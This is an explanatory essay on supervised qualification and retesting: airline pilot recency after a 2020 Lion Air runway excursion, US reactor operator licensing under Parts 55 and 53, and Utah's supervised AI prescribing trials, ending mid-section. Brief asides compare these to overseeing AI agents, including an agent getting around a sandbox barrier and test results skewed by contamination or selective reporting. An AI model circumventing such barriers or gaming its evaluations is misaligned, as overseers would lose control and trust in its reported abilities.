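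Airlines brought pilots back mainly through simulators and supervised flights. According to Flying, many domestic pilots who normally make their required landings at work had to make them in a simulator during the pandemic. This was harder for airlines without their own simulators. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline with ten Airbus A330s, sent its A330 pilots to training companies in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, but travel restrictions hindered this, according to Carrier Management (2020).

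### The landing at Medan

On 15 September 2020 a Lion Air A330 flew from Jakarta to Medan with 307 passengers and 11 crew. It touched down in rain with its left wheels partly off the runway, ran through the grass for about 30 metres and then returned to the pavement. It broke two runway lights and cut two tyres, but nobody was hurt.

News reports presented the landing as a sign of the pandemic's effect on pilots. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the pilot had flown less than three hours in the previous 90 days and that the first officer had not flown since 1 February. Both facts are correct, but neither identifies who was landing the aeroplane.

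The "first officer" was a captain with more than 17,000 hours, though only 235 on the A330. He had just joined Lion Air from its Thai sister airline. This was the first of five supervised flights, or 25 hours, that he had to complete before commanding an A330 there. He sat in the captain's seat on the left and flew most of the way. An instructor with 2,216 hours on the A330 sat on the right and was legally in command.

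*A333, Medan Indonesia, 2020*, a summary of the preliminary investigation on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that the trainee then suggested the instructor take over because of storms near the airport. The instructor declined, but took control at about 1,000 feet on the final approach and switched off the autopilot at about 500 feet. Just before touchdown the trainee, who had not flown for seven and a half months, saw the aeroplane drifting towards the left edge of the runway and told the instructor to steer right.

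The instructor's lack of practice was specific to the right seat. According to *A333, Medan Indonesia, 2020*, he had last flown a month earlier, from the left seat, and had not flown from the right for more than six months. Lion Air's manual required captains who flew from the right seat to make at least one takeoff and landing from that side every 90 days, in an aeroplane or a simulator. A pilot in the right seat sees the runway from a different angle and uses the opposite hand for each control, so the gap could plausibly have contributed to a sideways misjudgement.

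The weather is another possible explanation, since the airport reported heavy rain, shifting winds and visibility of 700 metres around the time of landing. The instructor had also taken over late in the approach. AeroInside's *Lion A333 at Kuala Namu on Sep 15th 2020* quotes Indonesia's investigators as finding that the airline had difficulty keeping its pilots proficient and in recent practice during the pandemic. But their preliminary report described the conditions the crew were working in and did not name a cause.

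On 26 May, Indonesia's regulator had let airlines assign pilots who had not made three landings in 90 days. The next day it let airlines postpone proficiency checks by up to six months, but only for pilots with more than three years or 2,000 hours on the type, and only after ground training and a risk assessment. The instructor qualified for a postponed check. He had long experience on the A330 but no recent practice in the right seat, from which he had to land that day.

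The investigators recommended that the regulator either write guidance on how airlines should use the relief from recent-experience rules or require airlines to follow guidance that ICAO had already published.

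## Licensing a reactor operator in stages

Reactor trainees do their supervised work before the licensing examination, whereas airline pilots do theirs afterward. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026) gives the rules for the power reactors now running in the United States. Since April 2026, companies planning new reactors have been able to use Part 53 instead, under which the operators of some plants will never take a government examination.

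### At the controls without a licence

Section 55.13 lets trainees in an approved programme operate a reactor's controls while a licensed operator or senior operator is present and directing them. Students at research and training reactors have a similar exemption. Workers who load or unload fuel may have no plans to apply for a licence, but their supervisor must be a senior operator.

The licensed operator must both be present and direct the trainee, so watching a video feed from another building does not qualify, and neither does sitting nearby doing paperwork.

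A check pilot has a second set of flight controls and can take over from a newcomer who makes a mistake. In a reactor control room, the trainee and the supervisor share one panel, and some actions take effect as soon as the trainee turns a switch. Supervisors therefore commonly ask trainees to point to a control and say what they are about to do before touching it. This works because a reactor at steady power needs few adjustments in a shift. It would be much harder to supervise an AI agent this way if it took hundreds of steps an hour, unless the supervisor could pick out the few that matter.

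### Experience before the examination

The regulation sets no minimum number of years of experience, but the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.8 endorses an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.1, that does. A trainee operator generally needs about three years of power plant experience, including at least one at a nuclear plant. The trainee also spends at least three months on shift as an extra member of the crew.

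A reactor trainee is "extra" because the shift already has a full crew, and it still has one if the trainee is slow or confused. A new airline pilot under supervision, by contrast, fills one of the two required seats, so the flight depends on the newcomer from the first day. The disadvantage of being extra is that the reactor trainee may spend much of those three months watching other people work.

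Section 55.31 therefore requires some practice at the controls. Before applying, the trainee must make at least five significant control manipulations that affect the reactor's power or reactivity. The options include:

- starting up or shutting down the reactor;
- changing power by 10 percent or more with the control rods in manual;
- adding or diluting boron, which absorbs neutrons, while the reactor is producing power;
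- responding to a control rod that has dropped or is in the wrong position;
- taking over when an automatic control system that affects reactivity fails.

The trainee can make all five on the real reactor or on a plant-referenced simulator. Nuclear plants usually run at full power for months, and a company loses money if it reduces power so a trainee can practise. The simulator avoids that cost, but someone could legally become a licensed operator without ever changing the real reactor's power.

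The regulation limits this risk by setting standards for the simulator. The simulator must match the reactor's current fuel, and it must also let trainees complete the manipulations without departing from the plant's procedures or working around a fault in the simulation. For example, an instructor cannot tell a trainee to ignore a gauge that the simulator gets wrong. The company must keep testing the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies. If it has not fixed the problem behind a failed test by the time of an examination, it must make the test results available to the NRC.

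### What the employer certifies

Nobody can apply for a reactor operator's licence on their own. A representative of the company that will employ the applicant must ask the NRC in writing to give the examination. The company must also certify that the applicant has completed its training, is medically fit and will fill a position that the plant needs. An aspiring pilot can pay for lessons and earn certificates before any airline has shown interest.

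The company can describe the applicant's courses and experience in detail, or simply certify that the applicant has completed an NRC-approved programme based on a "systems approach to training". Such a programme has five elements:

1. Analyse the job systematically.
2. Derive learning objectives from that analysis.
3. Design and carry out the training around those objectives.
4. Evaluate whether trainees have mastered the objectives during training.
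5. Revise the training according to how people perform afterwards in the job.

The fifth element is easy to neglect. Suppose several newly licensed operators at a plant are slow to notice a drifting water-level instrument. Retraining would help those operators, but the company also has to ask why its course produced several people with the same weakness.

Because a company that is short of operators may be too generous, the NRC requires the applicant to pass an examination as well.

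### How the NRC builds the written examination

The examination follows NUREG-1021, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*. Section 55.40 requires the NRC to use the version in effect six months before the examination date, which gives applicants at least six months' notice of any revision.

The NRC publishes catalogues of the knowledge and abilities that operators need, with separate volumes for the main reactor designs. Each item has a rating for its importance to safe operation. Exam writers draw a random sample from the more important items, spread across categories such as plant systems and emergencies, then find or write a question for each. Random selection makes it harder for writers to favour topics they like or that their trainees know well.

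An applicant for an operator's licence answers 75 multiple-choice questions and needs 80 percent to pass. An applicant for a senior operator's licence answers another 25 questions on the senior job, and needs 80 percent overall and at least 70 percent on those 25. A senior applicant who gets 70 of the first 75 right but only 16 of the last 25 fails, despite scoring 86 percent overall. Without the separate threshold, an applicant who knew pumps and valves well could pass without knowing when the plant's licence requires a shutdown.

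The written examination separates strong applicants from weak ones well, but with only 75 questions it is much less reliable near the pass mark of 60, and some applicants who fall slightly short will pass. An applicant who could answer 75 percent of all the questions the examiners might have asked has about a one in five chance of passing, depending on which ones come up. An applicant who could answer 90 percent would almost never fail.

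This calculation treats the questions as a fresh random sample, but only some of them are fresh. NUREG-1021 lets writers take up to three-quarters of them from existing question banks, and trainees may have practised with those banks. Reusing questions helps examiners, who know how those questions have worked before, but a trainee can remember an answer without understanding it. Developers of AI models face the same problem on a larger scale when test questions turn up in a model's training data.

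### The operating test

The operating test must cover a representative sample of 13 kinds of task. Some are technical, such as reading instruments or controlling the systems that remove heat from the reactor. Others concern conduct, such as working in a control-room team while following the plant's procedures and staying within its licence.

In one part, applicants carry out short tasks, which NUREG-1021 calls "job performance measures". The examiner describes the state of the plant and asks the applicant to do something, such as put a cooling system into service. Each task has a standard for success and some steps that are designated as critical. In some tasks, the usual method does not work. For example, the pump named in the procedure may fail to start, and the applicant has to recognise this and find the approved alternative. Applicants do some of these tasks in the control room or simulator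 and others in the plant, where they explain what they would do but do not touch the equipment.

For the other part, applicants work as a crew in the simulator. A scenario might begin with a routine power change. Then an instrument fails, a pipe starts to leak, and the reactor does not shut down automatically when it should, so an operator has to do it by hand. Examiners assess each applicant on competencies such as diagnosing the problem, using procedures, operating the controls and communicating. Missing a critical task counts heavily against an applicant.

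Examiners have to grade each person separately even though the crew works together. If one applicant misses an alarm and a colleague points it out two seconds later, the plant is safe. An examiner who looked only at that outcome would give them the same grade, even though one noticed the alarm and the other didn't.

Generally, around nine in ten applicants pass. That could be because companies prepare people well and hold back those who are not ready, or because the examination is too easy, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which. Comparing the later mistakes of applicants who barely passed with those of applicants who passed comfortably would help, but serious operating errors are rare and crews make many of them jointly.

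### Who writes the questions and who keeps them secret

Under section 55.40, the company may write, supervise and grade the written examination. It may also write the operating test, but NRC examiners conduct and grade it. The division makes sense because deciding whether an applicant responded well to a leak requires much more judgement than marking a multiple-choice paper.

If a company writes its own examination, a company representative must approve the draft before it goes to the NRC for approval. The NRC can also insist on writing the examination itself, and it must write it if the company asks.

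Letting the company write the test creates a security problem, because the people who know the plant well enough to write good questions often train the applicants too. Under NUREG-1021, staff who know what is in a test sign a security agreement. From then until the test is over, they may not teach or evaluate the applicants taking it. A small training department can therefore lose some of its best instructors in the final weeks before the test, when applicants most want their help.

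Section 55.49 forbids any activity that compromises the integrity of an examination, "regardless of intent", including activities that would have affected the fairness of the test if nobody had caught them. If an instructor accidentally leaves a draft scenario on a shared computer and a colleague finds it before any applicant does, the company may still have broken the rule. Companies therefore have a reason to look for weak points in their security before applicants benefit from them. The rule also covers the preparation of applications, so a false entry in a trainee's experience record can violate it.

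### Failing and trying again

An applicant who fails must wait before applying again, and the wait grows with each failure. Under Section 55.35, the wait starts on the date the NRC denies the application, not the date of the test.

| Application | Earliest date |
|---|---|
| Second | Two months after the first denial |
| Third | Six months after the second denial |
| Fourth and later | Two years after the previous denial |

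Each new application must describe the applicant's additional training. For the second application, the company must also certify that the applicant is ready for re-examination. An applicant who passed either the written examination or the operating test can ask the NRC to be excused from retaking it, but the NRC may refuse.

These waits make it harder to pass by luck. If the applicant with a one in five chance of passing the written examination learned nothing between attempts, three attempts would give about a 49 percent chance of passing at least once, and ten would give 89 percent. Under the NRC's rules, ten attempts would take more than 14 years. A developer could put an AI agent through ten versions of a test in a morning and report only the one it passed. A waiting period would not help much, because the agent does not need time to study. Requiring the developer to report every attempt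 would address the problem more directly.

The NRC can waive the examination for an operator moving from a comparable plant only if the operator's experience there falls within the two years before the application. It may accept a certificate from the previous employer as proof of past performance, including roughly how many hours the person operated the controls. The new employer can certify that the applicant has learned the new plant. The NRC may therefore rely on one company that is losing the operator and another that wants to hire them. The previous employer's account is still useful. When Colgan Air hired the captain of flight 3407, he had failed three practical tests, and the airline did not learn about two of them before hiring him.

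### Becoming a senior operator

The senior operator's examination covers everything in the operator's examination plus seven more subjects, including the limits in the plant's licence and the reasons for them, radiation hazards, fuel handling, and choosing the right procedure in an emergency. An operator can often succeed by carrying out a procedure correctly, but a senior operator also has to recognise when the crew is using the wrong one.

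Many senior operators start as licensed operators and normally work in that job for about a year before they upgrade. They do not have to repeat the five control manipulations, because the NRC accepts the company's certificate that they have operated the plant's controls successfully.

But a person can also go straight to a senior licence. The industry calls these applicants "instant" senior operators, and many are engineers who have worked elsewhere at a nuclear plant. They take the full examination, but they may end up directing people whose job they have never held. Airline pilots have no equivalent route, since they need 1,000 hours of airline service before they can become captains. The case for the direct route is that engineers often understand the whole plant well, and that directing a crew is a different skill from operating a panel. Still, a year as an operator would show them how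 instructions sound to the person carrying them out, and let their colleagues see how they behave under pressure.

### One trainee's timeline

Suppose a woman takes a job at a nuclear plant after working for two years at a gas-fired power station. The dates and scores below are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Starts as a non-licensed operator, looking after pumps and valves |
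| September 2024 | Joins the plant's class for licence applicants |
| October to December 2025 | Works on shift as an extra member of the crew |
| January 2026 | Completes her fifth control manipulation, having made two on the reactor and three on the simulator |
| February 2026 | The company certifies her training and asks the NRC to examine her |
| March 2026 | Passes the operating test but gets 58 of 75 on the written examination, two short of a pass |
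| 10 April 2026 | The NRC denies her application |
| 12 June 2026 | Applies again after extra training and asks not to repeat the operating test |
| August 2026 | Gets 66 of 75 on a new written examination |
| 4 September 2026 | Receives her operator's licence |
| Autumn 2027 | Has enough licensed experience to begin training for the senior licence |

She could not have applied again before 10 June. If the NRC had denied her second application on 4 September, she would have had to wait until March 2027 to apply a third time. After a third denial she would have had to wait another two years, and by then the company might well have moved her to a different job.

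Failing delays her independence, but while she waits for the second examination she can still operate the controls as a trainee, with a licensed operator present and directing her. From 4 September, she can operate them without another operator directing each action. She has no equivalent of a new airline pilot's 25 supervised hours to complete, but she joins a crew under a senior operator, and a senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running.

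The operator's licence lasts six years if she stays with the company, passes its continuing tests and works enough shifts to keep her active status. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strongly influenced these requirements.

### Part 53 and the generally licensed operator

Part 55 assumes that operators may have to act correctly to limit an accident. Designers of some new reactors say these reactors will shut down and cool themselves without anyone's help. If that is true, a long government examination in emergency response may test skills that their operators do not need.

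The NRC wrote Part 53 partly for such designs. It published the final rule on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get License Tweaks* reports that the rule took effect on 29 April. Companies can use it for many kinds of reactor, including those not cooled by ordinary water.

Part 53 classifies plants by whether they depend on human action to limit the consequences of an accident. At plants that do, each operator still needs an individual licence, which requires passing an examination. The NRC's October 2024 draft would let the company propose an examination suited to its own design instead of following NUREG-1021.

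A plant that meets the criteria in section 53.800 can use "generally licensed" operators. A general licence covers anyone who meets its conditions, without a separate application to the NRC for each person. In the 2024 draft, the criteria were broadly that:

- the plant meets its limits on radiation exposure after an accident without relying on human action;
- the safety analysis needs no human action to deal with any of the events that the plant must be able to withstand;
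- the designers have not assigned any necessary safety function to a person;
- the safety features work through the reactor's inherent characteristics, or have protection against people disabling or overriding them;
- the plant has adequate layers of backup protection without counting human action as one of them.

The fourth criterion matters because an operator who is not needed can still make things worse. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. A design that works well only when everyone leaves it alone would not meet this criterion.

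Under the draft, the company must still train generally licensed operators, examine them before they start work and keep testing them afterwards, using a programme that the NRC has approved. The operators still monitor the plant, and they must be able to shut down the reactor and carry out their duties in the emergency plan. The NRC checks the programme and the plant design instead of examining each operator and issuing individual licences.

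This arrangement relies much more on the safety analysis. Under Part 55, an examiner can identify a weak applicant before that person takes charge of anything. If the analysis of a new reactor has missed a way an operator could cause harm, an examination may have been one of the few things that would have helped. The NRC also has to judge a new design before it has a long operating record. But requiring operators to train for actions that would not affect safety adds cost and could take time away from tasks that do, such as maintenance.

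No fleet of Part 53 plants has operated long enough to settle the argument, but the approach is still a useful example for anyone deploying an AI agent. A company worried about an agent deleting customer records could spend months testing whether it does, or it could give the agent a copy of the records and no way to change the originals. With the second approach, the company needs to know less about the agent, provided the barrier works and the agent cannot get around it.

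### The September 2026 proposal

In September 2026, the NRC proposed changing the rules for existing plants too, as part of the response to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026) lists the proposal under docket NRC-2025-1138 as "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight".

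The NRC's published summary of the changes, as gHale reports it, has a single line about operators, which states that the proposal would add flexibility for licensing control-room staff. The summary also covers earthquake design and the funds that pay for dismantling old plants. The proposal would apply to existing plants and new applicants, and the public had 30 days to comment after it was published in the Federal Register.

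"Flexibility" could describe changes with very different effects. Accepting a wider range of work experience would let more people reach the examination, but they would still have to pass it. Giving companies more control over the operating test would be a bigger step, because that is when someone from outside the company watches each applicant at work.

The proposal is not yet final. In February the NRC planned to publish it in May and finish by 23 November 2026, but by September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. On 28 October, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that the NRC had completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. That rule lets companies use test data from government reactor programmes when they apply to build commercial plants, but it does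 not change how operators qualify.

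## Three Mile Island and the retesting of reactor operators

Most of the rules on retesting licensed reactor operators and on the shifts they must work took their present form after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The operators on duty held valid licences, but they cut back the emergency cooling water that would have protected the reactor.

### What the crew saw

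Three Mile Island's Unit 2 cooled its reactor core with water kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controlled that pressure, using a cushion of steam above a pool of water. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so operators inferred it from the water level in the pressuriser.

At about four in the morning, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Within seconds the pressure rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system was sending power to open it.

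After two minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that emergency pumps began injecting water. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, because water in the reactor had started to boil and the steam was pushing water up into the tank. The crew saw the pressure falling, which suggested a leak, and the level rising, which suggested too much water.

Instructors had prepared the crew for too much water, teaching them not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure and might damage the pipes. Less than five minutes after the accident began, the crew shut off one emergency pump and reduced the flow from the other.

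More than 100 alarms were going off by then. Eight minutes in, an operator found that two closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, probably because someone had left them closed after a test two days earlier. That mistake did little damage to the core, but it distracted the crew. The leak continued until 6.22, when a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suggested closing a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the core was badly overheated, and about half of it eventually melted.

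### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling running. But it put most of the blame elsewhere, criticising the control room's design, the plant's procedures and the NRC, and calling the operators' training "greatly deficient".

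The operators' training had met the NRC's standards, and candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations. But the commission found that a candidate could fail the sections on emergency procedures and equipment and still pass on the average score. The operators had also practised on a simulator belonging to Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, but before the accident it could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell.

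This combination had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes, so no serious damage followed. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the company did not send its customers new instructions before March 1979.

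A harder examination might not have helped. The instructors, the simulator's designers and the examiners all made the same assumptions about how a leak would look, so a candidate who had learned those assumptions well would have scored well. The same could happen with an AI agent if its developer bases the training tasks and the tests on one set of assumptions.

The commission recommended requiring operators to pass every part of the examination, train regularly on a simulator and be retested by the NRC when they renewed their licences. It also wanted companies to keep updating their training with lessons from other plants.

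After the accident, the NRC sent a bulletin to every operating plant asking what number and percentage of operators had failed the annual requalification examination. It wanted the figures to help judge whether the companies' retraining worked. In 1980 it raised the pass mark for the written licensing examination from 70 percent to 80 percent overall, with at least 70 percent required in each section.

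### The 1987 revision

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress ordered the NRC to set rules on simulator training, operating tests on simulators, and retests of licensed operators that the NRC itself would conduct. The NRC proposed new rules in 1984 and published the final version, which rewrote Part 55, in the Federal Register (1987).

Simulators were the most expensive change. The revision gave companies four years to provide an acceptable one, and made approval easiest for a plant-referenced simulator. A company could instead propose using another device, or the plant itself, for part of the test. Two NRC commissioners thought this was too lenient. James Asselstine argued that operators learn far more from moving controls and watching the simulated plant respond than from memorising emergency procedures. He and Frederick Bernthal wanted to require plant-specific simulators and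 grant exemptions for unusual cases.

The NRC was stricter about keeping simulators accurate. The industry had just removed from its own standard the requirement to repeat a simulator's performance tests every four years. The NRC kept the four-year cycle, with about a quarter of the tests run each year, because a simulator that reproduces a malfunction incorrectly can teach operators the wrong response.

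The revision also changed where training and examination questions come from. Companies were already deriving learning objectives from analyses of the operator's job. Most commenters on this point wanted the NRC to base its examinations on those objectives, though some thought it was too early. The NRC agreed with the majority and said it would improve its own questions while the companies finished their analyses. Using these objectives ties the examination to the work, but a job analysis can still leave out an event that nobody has thought of.

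The draft rule required operators to be "actively and extensively engaged" in the job, and commenters did not know how much work that meant. Partly for this reason, the NRC replaced the phrase with a number of shifts per quarter and defined which shifts count. The operator must fill a crew position that the plant's licence requires a licensed person to hold, and must be responsible for its duties, so a shift spent in the control room as an extra person does not count.

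Licences had previously expired after two years. The NRC proposed extending them to five years to reduce paperwork, then settled on six so that renewals would fit with the medical examination required every two years. In exchange for the longer licence, each operator would have to pass an NRC written examination and operating test at least once every six years.

The NRC admitted that its estimates of costs and benefits were limited by a lack of extensive data on how much human performance improves with better licensing. Three Mile Island had shown how harmful poor training could be, but the NRC had little evidence on how much each new requirement would help.

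### Keeping a licence

Section 55.59 of the current rules, in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, covers requalification. Section 55.53 covers the shifts an operator must work. Together with the rules on renewal and medical fitness, they require the following:

| Requirement | How often |
|---|---|
| Complete a requalification programme | In cycles of up to 24 months, one after another |
| Pass an operating test | Every year |
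| Pass a comprehensive written examination | At least once every two years |
| Have a medical examination | Every two years |
| Work seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a licensed position | Every calendar quarter |
| Renew the licence | Every six years |

The regulation lists events that operators must practise. They practise some every year, including start-ups, shutdowns, losses of electrical power and leaks of coolant. The leak exercises must include small leaks and, at reactors like Three Mile Island's, must also cover how coolant behaves once it reaches its boiling point, which confused the crew in 1979. Operators practise other events, such as a dropped control rod or a broken steam line, every two years. A company can replace this list with a programme based on its own job analysis if the NRC approves.

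Failing a retest does not cancel the licence. Under section 55.59, the NRC may require more training, and proof that the operator has completed it, before returning the operator to licensed duties. The company must also provide an accelerated programme for anyone whose results clearly show the need. In practice, when an operator fails, the company takes them off licensed duties until they have retrained and passed. An operator who never passes cannot renew the licence.

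Companies must keep each operator's examination papers, answers, test results and extra training records until the licence is renewed, so an inspector can see what an operator got wrong two years ago and whether the company did anything about it. The NRC's proposed overhaul of September 2026 also aims to reduce routine record-keeping, according to gHale. If the reduction included these records, inspectors would lose some of their best evidence about how well retraining works.

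To renew a license, the operator reports roughly how many hours they have operated the plant, and the company certifies that they have completed requalification and done the job safely. The NRC also considers any violations or reprimands on file. The operator does not retake the original licensing exam.

### Active status and the 40-hour return

Operators must work enough shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Those who work fewer still hold a licence but cannot use it. Many plants have such people, often instructors or managers who keep up with requalification but rarely work in the control room.

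Each of an airline pilot's landings stops counting after 90 days, whereas the reactor rule counts shifts by calendar quarter. Counting by quarter is easier to administer but allows longer gaps. An operator could work five 12-hour shifts from 1 to 5 January and five more from 26 to 30 June, and stay active despite going 172 days between shifts.

To return, an inactive operator must spend at least 40 hours performing shift functions in the position they will fill, under the direction of a licensed operator or senior operator. The hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift turnover procedures, in which the outgoing crew tells the incoming one what has changed. A company representative then certifies that the hours are complete and that the operator's qualifications are current. The NRC does not have to approve each return.

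The tour and turnovers deal with a problem that a skills test would miss. An operator may remember how a cooling system works without knowing that a pump is out for repair this week. At Three Mile Island, the crew did not know that valves in the backup water supply had been closed for two days. Operators could still miss a closed valve during a tour or turnover, but both give a returning operator a chance to learn the plant's condition before taking responsibility for it.

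Someone who has kept up with requalification needs the same 40 hours to return whether they have missed one quarter or eight. A longer absence may still leave more to learn, and the company can ask for more than the minimum.

### One missed shift

Suppose an operator at a plant with 12-hour shifts works regularly from January to March 2026. He works four shifts in early April and then takes parental leave until 13 July.

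His licence remains active until the end of June because he worked enough shifts in the first quarter. It becomes inactive on 1 July because he worked only four of the five shifts required in the second quarter. If he had worked a fifth shift in April, he would have avoided the return process.

When he comes back, the company confirms that his medical examination is current and finds that he has missed a week of requalification classes. He makes them up on the simulator and in the classroom. From 20 July he works at the panel under the direction of a licensed operator. Three 12-hour shifts give him only 36 hours, so he needs part of a fourth. On these shifts he tours the plant and takes part in each turnover. He learns that engineers replaced a level instrument in May and that its alarm now sounds at a different setting.

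The company certifies him on 24 July, and he returns to duty. Under the 1987 definition, his supervised shifts do not appear to count towards the five he needs between July and September, because another operator was responsible for the position. So he still has to work five shifts of his own by 30 September to remain active in the autumn.

His annual operating test is in August. If he misses a critical task in the simulator, he leaves licensed duties again, even though he has just completed his 40 hours. The supervised hours bring him up to date on the plant, while the test checks whether he can handle an emergency that may never have occurred during his shifts.

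### What the NRC's own retests found

The best public evidence on retesting comes from the few years when the NRC tested licensed operators itself. It began using a new examination in October 1988. According to the NRC (1990), the tests were meant to judge how well each plant's programme kept operators competent and to let individual operators earn the pass they needed to renew their licences.

*Final Quarterly Status Report on the NRC Requalification Program* (Taylor, 1991) gave the commissioners the results up to November 1990. Of 1,795 licensed operators tested, 237 failed, or about 13 percent. The failure rate fell from 17 percent in the first year to 12 percent in the second, and the number of plant programmes the NRC rated unsatisfactory fell from 7 of 36 to 3 of 57.

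Results differed widely between plants, which the averages don't show. At Brunswick in North Carolina, 13 of 20 operators failed in May 1990, while all 16 passed at Prairie Island in Minnesota in October 1989. When so many operators fail at one plant, the training is a more likely cause than a chance cluster of weak operators.

The NRC later retested operators at all seven plants whose programmes it had rated unsatisfactory in the first year:

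| Plant | Failed in 1989 | Failed in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | 9 of 24 | 0 of 20 |
| Ginna | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Millstone 3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 17 |
| Nine Mile Point 2 | 10 of 29 | 0 of 15 |
| Point Beach | 5 of 12 | 1 of 15 |
| Turkey Point | 12 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Zion | 5 of 12 | 3 of 23 |

The plants' combined failure rate fell from 42 percent to 8 percent. Some improvement was likely anyway, because plants selected for one bad result tend to do better the next time. But only about one operator in ten failed at the other plants in the first year, and at that rate, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 12 failures out of 24.

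The improvement is good evidence that outside tests made companies act, but weaker evidence that operators became safer. Many companies had underestimated the work involved, and NRC examiners found poor test questions and unprepared company evaluators at many sites. By 1990 the companies knew what the NRC's examination was like, so some of the gain may have come from better preparation for the test. Taylor's figures do not show whether operators who passed made fewer mistakes at work.

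### Crews in the simulator

In the NRC's retest, 130 operators failed the simulator part, more than failed any other part, and 102 failed the written examination. About 65 percent of the 130 belonged to crews that also failed as a whole.

Taylor's staff considered grading only the crew in the simulator. They thought this would encourage teamwork and reduce stress, and that the rest of the examination would still identify weak individuals. The idea has some merit, since crews handle plant emergencies together. But the other 35 percent, about 45 people, failed even though their crews passed. Their colleagues may have covered for them, and might not always be there to do so. Many operators failed more than one part of the examination, so some of the 45 would still have failed on other parts, but Taylor did not report how many.

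Retesting may also reveal too little about crews if it uses only straightforward faults. At the Halden research laboratory in Norway, 14 licensed crews dealt with a burst steam generator tube in a simulator, once in a straightforward version and once with a second fault that hid the usual radiation signals. Without those signals, the crews took longer and the gap between the fastest and slowest was wider. A test that used only the straightforward version would have missed much of that difference. The simulator on which the Three Mile Island operators had trained had the same limitation.

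### Cheating and sleeping

A retest is useful only if the results are genuine. After the accident, the NRC required operators at Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 to pass new exams before the reactor could restart. Two shift supervisors cheated on these exams in April 1981, and the NRC had the operators take another set.

The investigation also examined an older case, from 1979, in which the supervisor of operations at Unit 2 handed in someone else's answers as part of his requalification and the company still certified him to the NRC for renewal of his licence. The NRC still relies on a company certificate at renewal, although it can now inspect the papers behind the certificate. The rule on examination integrity added in the 1987 revision covers retests as well as the first examination.

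Even honest retests reveal little about how operators behave on a quiet night. In March 1987, the month it published its revised rules, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. No operating test would have revealed this, because operators stay awake when an examiner is watching.

### The end of compulsory NRC retests

The NRC dropped its compulsory retest after a few years. Taylor (1993), in *Final Amendments to 10 CFR Part 55 on Renewal of Licenses*, asked the commissioners to remove it and have companies submit copies of their own tests instead. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995), the requirement ended on 11 March 1994. Companies now send in their tests only when the NRC asks for them.

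In 1987, Bernthal had wanted to relax the requirement only for companies that showed they could test their operators well, leaving examiners more time for the others. The system that replaced the requirement relies on inspecting every company's programme every two years. According to the NRC (1998), the agency kept the option of giving its own examination if it lost confidence in a company's tests, but it gave none in the 1996 or 1997 financial years.

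Another benefit, NRC staff believed, was that operators felt less stress once their renewals no longer depended on an NRC examination, and the NRC (1996) said that feedback from licensees supported this. Less stress could make the results more accurate if anxiety had caused competent people to fail. But operators may also feel less stress because the employer's test is easier, and this kind of feedback cannot show which explanation is right.

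Failure rates could have helped, but the NRC (1997) reported that it no longer tracked how many operators and crews failed their requalification tests. Inspectors still review results at individual plants. Nationally, the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results* lists results for initial licensing examinations but only inspection dates for requalification.

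## Utah's supervised trials of AI that prescribes medicine

Utah has begun trials of AI prescribing that resemble a new airline pilot's supervised flying. The company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there since about December 2025. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments. Both trials start with a doctor approving every prescription. In the next stage, doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that they check only a sample.

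Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a particular rule for one company's AI product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must work with the agency that regulates the industry. For these trials, that is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The agreements suspend certain rules during a trial but don't give the AI its own licence, which some researchers have proposed.

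### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. It then asks whether the medicine is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The patient pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

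The AI may renew only drugs on an agreed list of 192 entries, ranging from vitamins to blood thinners. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

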